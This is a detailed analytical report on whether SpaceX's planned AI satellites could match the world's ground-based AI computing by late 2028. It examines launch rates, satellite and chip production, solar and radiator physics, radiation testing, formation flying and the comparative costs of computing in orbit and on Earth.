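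The case against the 2028 date is much stronger, because nearly everything in the fast scenario has to happen in the next year or so, and in the right order. A very good result would be 10 to 40 Starship launches a month by December 2028, which would require the flight rate to double every four to six months. If all those flights carried AI satellites, they would add 0.05 to 0.4 gigawatts in orbit that month. That is at most a fifth of what the world will probably add on the ground that month, and more probably a few percent.

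## Whether enough satellites and chips can be made

Even with unlimited rockets, SpaceX would have to build enough satellites to fill them. A gigawatt of computing would take about 6,700 AI1 satellites if the June design ran at its 150-kilowatt peak. At average power, it would take 5,700 to 8,300, depending on the design. To match the computing capacity the world will probably add on the ground in late 2028, SpaceX would have to build 11,400 to 20,000 of the larger satellites a month, or one every two to four minutes.

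SpaceX's finance chief, Johnsen, said in June that the company builds thousands of satellites a year, 张 reports. Falcon 9 flew 21 Starlink missions in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界, and it normally carries 25 to 29 satellites, which gives a closer estimate of about 200 satellites launched a month. Musk's forecast would require roughly 60 to 100 times as many, and each AI1 satellite would be several times as heavy as the Starlinks that Falcon carries.

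Nobody has made satellites at the required rate, but a large car factory makes cars at that rate, and a car weighs about as much as one of these satellites, two tons. Tesla delivered its first Model 3 in July 2017 and was making 5,000 a week by the end of June 2018, half a year later than Musk had promised. If SpaceX started making AI1 in late 2027 and matched that record, it would reach the required rate around the end of 2028. However, Tesla could buy most of its parts from an industry that already made them by the million, while nobody yet makes large folding radiators for satellites in such numbers.

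Musk argues that the AI satellite is easier to design than a Starlink satellite. In a June video, he said it is mostly solar cells, a radiator and laser links, without Starlink's complicated antennas (Grush and Arroyo, 2026, *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite*). He may well be right about the design, but a satellite with 600 square meters of solar panel is still a lot to build.

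### Gigasat

SpaceX plans to make its AI1 satellites at Gigasat, a factory in Bastrop, Texas, with more than 11 million square feet of buildings on over 1,000 acres. *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* (Uko, 2026) and *SpaceX factory could transform how future AI computing infrastructure* (Udinmwen, 2026) both give the goal as 1 gigawatt of satellites a year by late 2027. That is consistent with SpaceX's promise of "thousands of AI satellites starting as soon as late 2027", since a gigawatt takes 5,700 to 8,300 satellites.

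A gigawatt a year is 0.08 gigawatts a month, or 2% to 4% of what the world will probably be adding on the ground. If Gigasat reached its goal on time, SpaceX would have about a year to increase output 24 to 42 times to match that. Uko reports that Musk thought 100 gigawatts might be possible by 2030. If Musk meant a yearly rate, as Johnsen did when giving the same figure, growth at a steady percentage from Gigasat's goal to 100 gigawatts a year would give these monthly outputs.

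| Month | GW per month, if 100 GW a year comes at the start of 2030 | GW per month, if it comes at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| December 2028 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| December 2029 | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| December 2030 | | 8.3 |

If the world keeps adding 2 to 3.5 gigawatts a month on the ground, orbit would overtake that monthly rate between May and August 2029 on the faster schedule, and in the first half of 2030 on the slower one. Musk's October forecast therefore requires faster satellite production than the targets he gave in June. But the June targets fit the narrower reading of the forecast, in which orbit only has to beat SpaceX's own ground sites. On the faster schedule, SpaceX would make 0.83 gigawatts of satellites in December 2028, the same amount it would add on the ground that month at 10 gigawatts a year.

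Progress at Bastrop is hard to judge from outside. In August SpaceX was working on a new, year-long stage of expansion there, according to Jin (2026), in *Тут собирают спутники Starlink*. That stage would end only months before the first AI satellites are due. Gigasat would be a million square feet bigger than Tesla's factory near Austin, according to The Real Deal's *Musk’s SpaceX eyes 11M sf “Gigasat” factory in Bastrop County* (2026). Tesla took 21 months from breaking ground there to delivering cars. If Gigasat took 21 months from its unveiling, it would start production in March 2028, though SpaceX could start sooner in one building while it finishes the others.

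Starlink will compete with the AI satellites for engineers and suppliers. On the October earnings call, Musk said he expected Starlink to reach its planned 100,000 satellites in roughly three years. That would take an average of about 2,500 new satellites a month, around twelve times the present launch rate, not counting any AI satellites.

Starlink V3 will be an early test of whether SpaceX can make and launch enough satellites, because AI1 is an enlarged V3. In August, Musk expected to have about 1,000 V3s in orbit by the second quarter of 2027, according to SpaceX's transcript. By mid-November, SpaceX had put 52 into service orbits, so it needs to add about 130 a month. If it can't make and launch V3s at that rate by the middle of 2027, it won't be able to produce and launch thousands of AI1s a month in 2028.

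### Solar panels

Gigasat will be largely a solar panel factory. The Real Deal describes it as an expansion of SpaceX's existing solar plant, and Grush and Arroyo report that several of its buildings will make the satellites' panels. The June design uses 600 square meters of panel per satellite, which comes to 5 square kilometers for each gigawatt of average computing. Matching the world would take 10 to 17.5 square kilometers of panel a month. Gigasat has about one square kilometer of floor space, so each month it would have to make panels covering at least ten times its floor area.

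The solar cells should be easier to get. Many spacecraft use gallium arsenide cells, which convert around 30% of sunlight but are expensive and made in small quantities. AI1's panels convert about 18% (250 of roughly 1,360 watts per square meter), which suggests they use ordinary silicon. The satellites would need 30 to 53 gigawatts of panels a year, less than a tenth of the world's current output of silicon panels.

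Most of those factories are in China, and US tariffs make their cells expensive to import. Musk wants to make cells in the United States. At Davos in January 2026, he said SpaceX and Tesla were each working toward 100 gigawatts of solar manufacturing a year, and guessed it would take about three years. Even if SpaceX reached only half its target by the end of 2028, it would have nearly enough cells. Assembling them into panels that fold up for launch looks like the harder job.

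### Terafab

SpaceX and Tesla are planning a chip plant called Terafab, and Johnsen said the basic reason was worry about supply. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's own AI chips both come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and SpaceX can't launch 100 gigawatts a year without a steady supply of chips that tariffs don't disrupt. Intel has joined the project. Johnsen thinks the only remaining risk is capital, because SpaceX and Tesla would commit to taking everything the plant makes. But there is also a risk that too many of the chips won't work, which is a common problem in new chip plants.

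Terafab will be built in Grimes County, Texas. According to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026), it will have over 100 million square feet of manufacturing space and employ at least 3,000 people. It is meant to produce a terawatt of computing a year, or 83 gigawatts a month, which is more than twenty times what the world will probably be adding on the ground each month in late 2028. The initial $16.8 billion is closer to the price of one ordinary advanced chip plant than to the price of a plant on that scale.

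Musk hopes that Terafab, SpaceX and Tesla's chip project, will reach volume production by the third quarter of 2028. He put "big error bars" on that date and called the schedule "very aggressive", according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). Terafab would have to go from the start of construction to volume production in about two years. TSMC took about three and a half years at its first plant in Arizona, even though it was already making the same kind of chip in Taiwan.

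Even if Terafab stays on schedule, its chips would come too late for December 2028. An advanced chip takes about three months to make, and then it must be packaged, tested, built into a computer and launched. AI1 is also designed around Nvidia's processors, so a different chip would need a different computer. Tesla will want some of the output too. Yu (2026) describes the plant in *Inside Terafab* as a way to secure computing for Tesla as well as for SpaceX and its AI arm. The AI satellites of 2028 will almost certainly carry chips from TSMC, which also supplies data centers on the ground.

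### If chips are the limit

If chips are scarcer than electricity, a ground site could have used any processor that SpaceX puts in a satellite, and probably sooner, since the chip would not have to wait for a launch. In August Musk guessed that Rubin chips would earn $30 to $50 per watt, presumably per year. At that rate, delaying a gigawatt of chips by three months would forgo $7.5 billion to $12.5 billion in revenue.

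A chip shortage would also make it easier for orbit to take the lead, because each chip sent there is one fewer for data centers on Earth. The table assumes 2.5 kilowatts per Rubin GPU and 175 kilowatts per satellite. In the first row, data centers on Earth add 2 to 3.5 gigawatts a month, and there are enough extra chips for orbit. In the second, the world's chip makers supply only enough for 2 to 3.5 gigawatts a month across Earth and orbit combined.

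| What is scarce in late 2028 | Orbit must add more than (GW per month) | Satellites per month | GPUs sent to orbit per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power on the ground | 2.0–3.5 | 11,400–20,000 | 800,000–1,400,000 |
| Chips | 1.0–1.75 | 5,700–10,000 | 400,000–700,000 |

In the second case, however, SpaceX would have to get more than half of the world's AI chips and launch all of them. Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centers, and Chinese companies increasingly use Chinese chips. If Nvidia makes about 60% of the world's AI computing, roughly its recent share, SpaceX would need five-sixths of Nvidia's output, leaving one-sixth for all of Nvidia's other customers.

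Musk said in August that Nvidia had agreed to supply SpaceX with a "very significant percent" of its GPUs in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that SpaceX's purchases that year would equal 29% to 58% of Nvidia's current annual revenue. Nvidia's largest direct customer today accounts for 16%.

Those chips are for use on the ground. *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*, published by The Decoder, made its estimate in August, when the target was lower. Adding 10 gigawatts in 2027 would take about 4 million GPUs. Musk also wants a single training cluster of 440,000 Rubin GPUs by the end of June 2027, which would use as many chips as 6,100 AI satellites.

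### If power is the limit

Musk replies that chip makers will soon produce more AI chips than can be powered on Earth. He said at Davos that this might happen before the end of 2026. Launching chips that would otherwise sit without power and earn nothing would not reduce computing on the ground. His worry was reasonable, since Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said in late 2025 that he had chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in.

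Musk has named different limiting factors this year. On the August earnings call he said it was memory, the chips that hold data for the processors. Memory output was growing by about 20% a year, while demand was growing by 200% or more. At those rates, in two years output would be 1.4 times as high and demand at least nine times. Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026) also described chips and memory as the physical limits on the company's construction. On the October call Musk named power and cooling instead. Yu (2026), in *SpaceX pushes AI scaling into industrial realm*, drew the same conclusion from that call.

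The two statements can both be true if SpaceX is in a different position from its rivals. Musk said in August that SpaceX plans for surplus power and cooling because GPUs are the expensive part and leaving them idle would be wasteful. A company that follows this policy will run short of chips before it runs short of power. That would give SpaceX less reason than its rivals to send chips to orbit, even though it is the only company planning to launch AI satellites in such numbers.

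Those rivals couldn't simply hand over their idle chips, because boards built for a rack on the ground don't fit Kyber Galaxy, the version Nvidia designed for orbit. A buyer therefore has to choose between ground and orbit when ordering, months before knowing whether a site will have power. SpaceX could avoid this problem for its own chips if it carries out its plan to use the satellite's computer on the ground too.

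### What 200,000 processors a month shows

SpaceX's own construction is the best available test of which input is scarcer. Musk expected it to add 200,000 GB300 processors a month for the rest of 2026, a pace it had not yet reached. At Cape Fear Advisors' estimate of 1.4 to 2.0 kilowatts per processor, SpaceX added only 50,000 to 70,000 a month in the third quarter. On a call in October, Johnsen expected capacity to be about 2 to 2.2 gigawatts by the end of the month. That would be an increase of 0.3 to 0.5 gigawatts in one month, which would fit Musk's figure.

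At that pace, power seems to be arriving slightly later than the chips. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reports that SpaceX planned to add that many GPUs by the end of the year and was building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring its systems fully online. By Musk's rule of thumb, 660,000 GB300s need 2 gigawatts of generation. Some chips may therefore be waiting for electricity. SpaceX's reported capacity would not show this, because nameplate compute includes installed processors even if they have no power. But a power plant on the ground can end that wait in months, well before the first AI1 flies.

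The same 200,000 GPUs a month would fill about 2,800 satellites, at 72 per satellite. If they were all Rubins, they would add half a gigawatt a month, at most a quarter of what the world will probably be adding on the ground in late 2028. Even if a chip shortage halved the amount added on the ground, SpaceX would need two to three and a half times as many processors as it now expects to install to match it, and would have to stop installing them on the ground.

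On this evidence, power shortages delay particular sites by months, while the shortage of memory and advanced chips affects the whole industry and could last for years. This could change if chip makers expand faster than expected or if moratoriums spread. But by late 2028, many of the gas turbines and power plants now on order should be running, while Terafab will have barely started. Chips will therefore probably be scarcer than electricity by the date in Musk's forecast, and most buyers will be able to power their chips on Earth.

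## How satellites power and cool AI chips, and what has been tested

Even if SpaceX can build and launch as many AI satellites as Musk's forecast requires, each one must collect enough sunlight to run its chips and shed nearly all of that energy as heat. Basic physics gives the required size of the solar panels and radiators fairly exactly. It is harder to calculate how long the chips would last in orbit, and experiments so far have been small.

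### Power from sunlight

A solar panel's output per square meter is the strength of sunlight in orbit (about 1,361 watts per square meter) times the panel's efficiency, the share of sunlight it turns into electricity. The table shows how much panel area AI1 would need for the 150 kilowatts SpaceX announced in June and for the 250 kilowatts Musk described later.

| Panel efficiency | Watts per square meter | Area for 150 kW (m²) | Area for 250 kW (m²) |
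|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (gallium arsenide) | 408 | 367 | 612 |
| 22% (good silicon) | 299 | 501 | 835 |
| 18.4% (SpaceX's figure) | 250 | 600 | 1,000 |

SpaceX's figure looks realistic. Project Suncatcher's founding paper at Google, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), estimates that Starlink's panels produce about 270 watts per square meter, assuming 22% efficient cells that cover 90% of the surface. Silicon cells lose roughly a third of a percent of their output for each degree of warming, which would account for most of the difference between that estimate and SpaceX's figure.

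During the season when the satellite crosses the Earth's shadow, running the computer at its 120-kilowatt average through 20 minutes of darkness takes 40 kilowatt-hours. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, that requires 200 kilograms of battery, about a tenth of the satellite's weight. In practice the satellite would need a larger battery, because the season lasts about three months and fully discharging the battery on every orbit would wear it out. SpaceX could instead switch the chips off in the dark, which would lose at most about 5% of the year's computing.

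### What "five times the yield" leaves out

Google's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025) puts orbit's advantage at up to eight times, higher than Johnsen's factor of five and Forethought's estimate of three to five. These figures are compatible because they assume different panels on Earth. In constant sunlight, a square meter in orbit receives about 11,900 kilowatt-hours a year. The ground figures below are typical values.

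| Panel on Earth | Sunlight received (kWh per m² per year) | Orbit's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Desert, turning to follow the Sun | 3,000 | 4 times |
| Desert, fixed | 2,400 | 5 times |
| Mid-latitudes, fixed | 1,500 | 8 times |
| Northern Germany, fixed | 1,200 | 10 times |

Johnsen's factor of five is therefore reasonable for a good site. But a company on Earth can make up the difference by installing five panels instead of one, without having to launch them. Radiation also degrades solar cells in orbit, so the advantage shrinks over the satellite's life.

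The ratio is also relevant only to data centers on Earth that run on solar power, and most do not. SpaceX's own sites rely heavily on gas turbines, which work at night. Orbit looks better against a ground site that runs on solar power alone, because that site would need enough batteries to run through every night and some backup for cloudy weeks.

### The size of the radiators

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the rate at which a radiator loses heat:

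P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the power radiated in watts, A is the area of the surface, and T is its temperature in kelvins, counted from absolute zero. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect radiator's output that the surface emits at the same temperature, about 0.9 for a good coating.

At 60 °C, or 333 kelvins, a surface with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates about 629 watts per square meter. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so each square meter of panel loses 1,257 watts. Radiating 150,000 watts therefore takes 119 square meters of panel, a little less than half a tennis court.

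Because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, a hotter radiator can be much smaller. The same satellite would need 199 square meters of radiator at 20 °C but only 94 at 80 °C. Engineers therefore want the radiator as hot as possible, but it has to stay cooler than the chips, or heat will not flow into it.

The Earth and the Sun also warm the radiator. The next table includes this heat at an altitude of 600 kilometers, again for 150 kilowatts at 60 °C.

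| Position of the radiator | Area needed (m²) |
|---|---|
| Both faces toward empty space | 119 |
| Edge-on to the Sun, warmed by the Earth | 131 |
| One white face toward the Sun, warmed by the Earth | 171 |

The last row assumes a coating that absorbs 20% of sunlight. A plain black radiator facing the Sun would absorb 1,225 watts per square meter, almost as much as it could lose. In an orbit along the line between day and night, the Sun stays on the same side of the satellite, so the satellite can easily keep its radiators edge-on to the Sun or in the shadow of its solar panels. AI1 should therefore need 130 to 170 square meters of radiator, less than a third of the area of its solar panels.

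### Is cooling trivial or impossible?

SpaceX correctly states on its page that "heat radiates freely into the vacuum of space," but it leaves out the weight of the cooling equipment. The International Space Station's main cooling system can remove about 70 kilowatts of heat. AI1 would have to remove more than twice as much, though it weighs about two tons and the station weighs more than 400.

Forethought estimates that the station's radiators remove about 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate, radiators for AI1 would weigh 11.5 tons, more than five times what the entire satellite should weigh. Forethought calculates that lightweight carbon fiber panels with special coatings could remove 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would reduce the radiators' weight to between 0.4 and 0.9 tons. Prototypes have shown the necessary material properties, but nobody has deployed such radiators at this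 size.

Cooling is also possible, as every large solar array in orbit already shows. About 817 kilowatts of sunlight would fall on AI1's 600 square meters of panel. The cells would turn 150 kilowatts into electricity and reflect perhaps 80. The rest, nearly 600 kilowatts, would become heat, about four times as much as the computer produces, and the panels would radiate it from their two faces without pumps.

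The computer is harder to cool because its heat comes from one small box. SpaceX plans to pump liquid to the radiators, while Google prefers heat pipes, according to The Decoder's *ai in space requires new cooling tech and cheap rockets*. A heat pipe is a sealed tube in which liquid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end, so it has no pump that can break. Heat pipes suit Google's small satellites, but moving 150 kilowatts over many meters with them is difficult. One leak could disable a satellite that uses pumped liquid, so SpaceX would probably need spare pumps and separate loops, which add weight.

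Weight is the best reason to doubt SpaceX's design figures. petecj2's *The Engineering Gauntlet* quotes Mike Safyan, an executive at Google's satellite partner Planet, who calls the radiators "a lot of surface area and mass". The newsletter also cites NASA studies in which radiators made up more than 40% of a space power system's weight.

Forethought's radiators would account for 0.7 to 1.5 of the 3.6 tons that a 250-kilowatt AI1 should weigh. The computer would add half a ton, if Nvidia meets the target described in GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026). That leaves 1.6 to 2.4 tons for everything else, including 1,000 square meters of solar panel. Even if the panels used the full 2.4 tons, they could weigh only 2.4 kilograms per square meter, compared with about 11 for a rooftop panel.

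Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that an existing satellite, the Starlink V2 Mini, produces 28 kilowatts and weighs 575 kilograms, or 49 kilowatts per ton. AI1 would need 70 kilowatts per ton, 44% more, while carrying a heavy computer and far larger radiators. A larger satellite can produce more power per ton because some of its parts don't grow in proportion to its power. Still, AI1's figure looks optimistic, and any extra weight would increase the number of launches.

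### Radiation

Over the years, radiation builds up charge in a chip's insulating layers, which degrades the chip. A single particle can also flip a bit, changing a stored number or crashing the machine.

Google tested both effects at a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put a Trillium TPU, one of Google's AI chips, and its server in a beam of 67-million-electronvolt protons while the chip ran memory tests, calculations and an AI model. They estimated that a chip in sun-synchronous orbit would receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 over a five-year life, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum. (The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation.)

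In radiation tests of a chip that Google designed for ordinary data centers, the memory began to malfunction after 2,000 rads, almost three times the dose expected over five years in orbit. One chip received 15,000 rads, twenty times the five-year dose, without permanent damage.

The results for sudden errors were more mixed. The table converts Google's measurements into yearly rates and then into the time between errors in a group of 10,000 chips.

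| Error | Dose per error (rads) | Errors per chip per year | Time between errors among 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result without any warning | 17 | 9 | 6 minutes |
| Memory error that stops the job | 44 | 3.4 | 15 minutes |
| Chip crash | 5,000 | 0.03 | 29 hours |

For a chip that answers one question a second, nine unnoticed errors a year affect about one answer in 3 million. Few users would notice, since AI models make mistakes far more often than that. But in training, thousands of chips combine their results at every step, so one wrong number can spread to the whole model. According to Сизов (2026), in *Перший супутник для центру обробки даних Google працює онлайн і пише вірші*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, Google concluded that such errors have minimal effects on running models but are a bigger problem for training them.

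The experiment had limits. Cosmic rays include nuclei much heavier than protons, and these nuclei deposit more energy when they hit a chip. AI1 would carry Nvidia's chips, and although Faisal reports that Kyber Galaxy is radiation-tolerant, its error rates could differ from those of Google's TPU. SpaceX's license covers orbits up to about 1,000 kilometers, where the Earth's inner radiation belt is stronger than at the 600 kilometers planned for AI1.

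### Failures that nobody can repair

Technicians replace TPUs that fail in Google's data centers, but a chip that fails in orbit stays broken, and its share of the solar panels and radiators goes unused. If 9% of the chips fail each year, as Forethought assumes, a satellite that starts with 72 GPUs will have about 45 working after five years. Over that time it will deliver roughly 80% of the computing it would have delivered with no failures.

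The 9% is an estimate based on chips on the ground, with allowances for radiation and mechanical faults. The true rate could be lower, because engineers can test the hardware for weeks before launch and discard parts that fail early. It could be higher, because a launch shakes the computer violently and a failed pump would disable all 72 GPUs at once. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that the simplest remedy is to carry spare chips, but these add weight.

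Brandon Lucia, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that the cost and complexity of upkeep in space grow "by a factor of 10, maybe a factor of 100" (*Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*, 2026). His estimate applies better to sending a technician to a satellite than to abandoning the satellite and launching another, which is what SpaceX would probably do.

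A satellite's five-year life is less of a drawback because AI chips become outdated in about the same time. But its panels, radiators and engines are wasted when they burn up with the computer, whereas a building on Earth can house several generations of chips.

### Links between satellites

Each chip in a training cluster on Earth exchanges hundreds of gigabits a second with other chips. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that Starlink's lasers carry about 100 gigabits a second over distances of up to 5,400 kilometers. If the 72 GPUs on one AI1 shared such a link, each would get about 1.4 gigabits a second. SpaceX could fit several lasers or faster ones, but it would need at least a hundred times the bandwidth to match a cluster on the ground.

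Google's solution is to fly the satellites close together. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so halving the distance gives the receiver four times as much light. Over 5,000 kilometers, a beam from a 10-centimeter telescope grows to at least 95 meters in radius, and the receiver collects less than two millionths of a watt. Within about 300 kilometers, the receiver collects enough light for the satellites to use the equipment that already connects data centers on Earth. With that equipment, one telescope can send 24 colors of infrared light at 400 gigabits a second each, or 9.6 terabits a second in total. At shorter distances, several beams can run side by side, four at 1.25 kilometers and sixteen at 320 meters.

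In the laboratory, Google used off-the-shelf parts to send 800 gigabits a second each way across a short open path. Counting both directions, that is a sixth of what it wants from one telescope. The experiment showed that the data equipment works without optical fiber, but it did not test aiming a beam between two moving satellites.

Google also simulated a formation of 81 satellites in a circle with a radius of one kilometer, at an average altitude of 650 kilometers, with neighbors about 100 to 200 meters apart. The satellites would follow slightly different orbits that all take the same time, so gravity would mostly keep them together. The group would change shape twice per orbit and return to its starting arrangement. The Earth's bulge slowly distorts the pattern, but Google found that adjusting the formation's shape by a fraction of a percent would reduce the velocity correction needed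 to less than 3 meters per second a year for each kilometer from the center, which takes very little fuel.

Nobody has flown 81 satellites in such a formation, and the simulation left out or simplified air resistance and other small forces. Satellites this close together can also block one another's radiated heat. AI1 has a wingspan of about 70 meters, so neighbors 100 meters apart would have only about 30 meters between their wingtips, and AI1 satellites could not simply use the same formation.

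### Which AI work fits in orbit

Answering queries is the task that best suits an AI1 satellite. Each of its 72 Rubin GPUs has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, for a total of about 20 terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter. Even a very large model therefore fits on one satellite, with enough memory left to serve many users at once.

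Distance would add little delay. The satellites would form a ring over the places where it is dawn or dusk, and a user at noon could be a quarter of the way around the world from it, or 11,000 kilometers. Light covers that distance in 37 milliseconds, so relaying a question and its answer would add about 75 milliseconds to the several seconds a chatbot often takes to write an answer. Work that needs large files from Earth, such as analyzing hours of video or searching a company's records, would depend much more on the radio and laser links to the ground.

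Training a large model is much harder. Suppose each satellite holds a copy of a trillion-parameter model and has to send its corrections after every step. At two bytes per parameter, that is 16 terabits. Sending them would take 160 seconds at 100 gigabits a second, or less than two seconds at Google's 9.6 terabits a second. The chips might need only a few seconds for the calculation itself.

Frequent failures add to the problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta had technicians on hand to replace parts.

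The division between running and training models isn't absolute. Much of modern training consists of a model attempting millions of tasks and learning from the results. Separate satellites can run these attempts, needing only occasional updates to the model. At 100 gigabits a second, a one-terabyte update takes 80 seconds to send. Researchers have also developed methods in which groups of chips train separately and combine their results only every few hundred steps.

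*Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes two networks. Free-flying satellites would handle communications and answer queries near their users, while tight formations in the sunlit orbit would serve as data centers for heavier work. SpaceX's plan for AI1 puts free-flying satellites in the sunlit orbit. This design is simpler to build and suits answering queries, which probably already takes up a large share of the world's AI computing. Training would remain mostly on Earth, but that alone would not prevent AI computing in orbit from overtaking computing on the ground.

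### AI chips in orbit so far

Starcloud launched its first satellite on November 2, 2025, on a SpaceX rocket. It carried one Nvidia H100, a GPU widely used in data centers, in a package about the size and weight of a small refrigerator. Within weeks the satellite was running Gemma, Google's family of small models, and sending answers to Earth, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*. This showed that a modern AI chip can survive a launch and work in space. But one chip is too few to measure a failure rate, and its heat is easy to remove.

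In Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*, Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, says heat and radiation are the two hardest problems. He expects the company's second satellite, carrying Bitcoin-mining chips, in early 2027. TechSpot's *Starcloud wants to mine Bitcoin in space* (2026) treats the satellite's cooling as an open question. Forethought reports that China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model in orbit.

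Google's prototype launched on October 1, 2026, on Transporter-18, a SpaceX flight shared by many small satellites (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). The satellite is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs. It generates up to one kilowatt but can run only one TPU at a time, for about 20 minutes. Google spent about three weeks checking the satellite's systems before sending the first question.

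On October 30, Google announced the first response from the AI chip aboard its Project Suncatcher prototype satellite. *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) calls the chip a data center class TPU. According to *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026), the satellite received a request for a haiku while passing over a ground station and returned the poem over Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic, using the Gemma 4 model. The team then asked for limericks and reports on the satellite's condition.

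Reports differ on why each session is short. Before the tests began, NPR reported that heat would limit sessions to 15 minutes, while TechCrunch later attributed the 20-minute length to the chip's demand for power. Both explanations could be true, since the satellite runs the model on stored solar energy and heats up while doing so. Even if it ran one session every orbit, its four chips would be working only about 5% of the time.

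A radiator of 0.8 square meters at 60 °C could remove a full kilowatt indefinitely, so the physics doesn't require such long pauses. The sessions are short because the satellite is small and simple. Travis Beals, who leads the project, called it "a very minimal test". Such short sessions cannot show whether a computer will stay cool at full power for months, which AI1 would have to do. Beals told NPR that even on this satellite, the radiators are among the heaviest parts.

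The prototype will be more useful for studying radiation. Google wants to operate it for a year and compare the chips' errors with its proton beam results. It plans to launch two more satellites in 2027, with more power and a laser link between them. Later satellites would carry dozens of TPUs each.

### From one kilowatt to a gigawatt

TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* points out that a one-gigawatt data center on Earth draws about a million times as much power as Google's prototype. The table breaks down the difference.

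| Unit | Power | Number needed for one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Suncatcher prototype | up to 1 kW | 1,000,000 |
| Starlink V2 Mini (Google's estimate) | 28 kW | 36,000 |
| AI1, June design, on average | 120 kW | 8,300 |
| AI1, November design, on average | 175 kW | 5,700 |
| A group of 81 AI1s of the June design | 9.7 MW | 103 |

SpaceX has less left to do than Google's prototype suggests. It already controls thousands of Starlink satellites and connects them by laser. AI1's 150-kilowatt array is about five times as powerful as a Starlink satellite's, though the increase in cooling is much larger. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) adds that software has to move work between satellites as their power, temperature and connections change, and recover when one of them fails. Starlink has solved only part of that problem.

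SpaceX has little time to learn from its first satellites. To match the AI computing being added on Earth by December 2028, it would have to start ordering parts for thousands of satellites per month before the first AI1 had been in orbit for a year. With Starlink, SpaceX often launched imperfect satellites and improved the next batch. It could do the same with AI1, but a fault that appeared only after a year, such as a slow leak in the cooling system, would by then be in thousands of satellites that nobody could repair.

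## What computing in orbit would cost

With current technology, an hour of AI computing would cost roughly four times as much in orbit as on Earth. Musk expects the costs to be equal around the end of 2028. Independent estimates of when that will happen range from 2029 to about 2040, and some analysts expect computing in orbit to stay slightly more expensive even after that.

### The parts of the bill

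The owner of a data center pays for chips, housing, power and upkeep. In orbit, a satellite and its launch replace the building and its power supply. *To Boldly Go*, a SemiAnalysis report (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), estimates the cost of both options for 16 Nvidia B300 GPUs that draw 30.5 kilowatts. It spreads the cost of each purchase, with interest, over the item's working life.

| Cost per GPU per hour, 2026 technology | In orbit | On Earth |
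|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $2.00 | $1.81 |
| Satellite and launch, or building | $6.29 | $0.36 |
| Operation, including electricity | $0.36 | $0.21 |
| Total | $8.64 | $2.37 |
| Total after allowing for failures | $10.91 | $2.49 |

On Earth, the computers account for three quarters of the total cost. They cost about $32 per watt, while the building costs about $12.50 per watt and lasts three times as long. Electricity, at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, comes to about 18 cents an hour, less than 8% of the total. Free sunlight can save only about that much, which supports Masayoshi Son's argument that electricity is too small a cost to justify moving computing to orbit.

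Higher financing costs cancel even that saving. Nishball and colleagues assume that investors would want a return of 15% a year on orbital data centers, compared with 10.3% for those on Earth, because the business is unproven. The higher rate adds 19 cents an hour to the cost of nearly identical computers.

If launches and satellites became cheap, chips would make up most of the cost of computing in orbit, as they do on Earth. Forethought assumes that computer hardware costs $25.6 billion per gigawatt in either place. That is 68% of the five-year cost of a data center on the grid, and 73% of the cost of one in orbit if launch costs $100 per kilogram.

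Free sunlight is worth more to a company that can't connect to the grid. Forethought calculates that solar panels, batteries and a backup gas turbine on Earth cost $5,590 for each kilowatt they supply around the clock for five years. Solar panels that supply the same power in orbit would cost $1,198 to make and weigh 17.6 kilograms, so the two options would cost the same if launching cost $250 per kilogram. But $5,590 is less than a quarter of what Forethought allows per kilowatt for the computers.

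### Launch

The cost of launching a watt of computing depends on the price per kilogram and on the satellite's specific power:

launch cost per watt = launch price in dollars per kilogram ÷ specific power in watts per kilogram

SpaceX's figure for AI1 is 70 kilowatts per ton, or 70 watts per kilogram. The table also shows the cost at 37 watts per kilogram, an estimate for today's Starlink satellites, and at 100 watts per kilogram, which Musk considers feasible.

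| Launch price per kilogram | Cost per watt at 37 W/kg | At 70 W/kg | At 100 W/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,600 | $97 | $51 | $36 |
| $1,500 | $41 | $21 | $15 |
| $500 | $14 | $7.10 | $5.00 |
| $200 | $5.40 | $2.90 | $2.00 |
| $100 | $2.70 | $1.40 | $1.00 |

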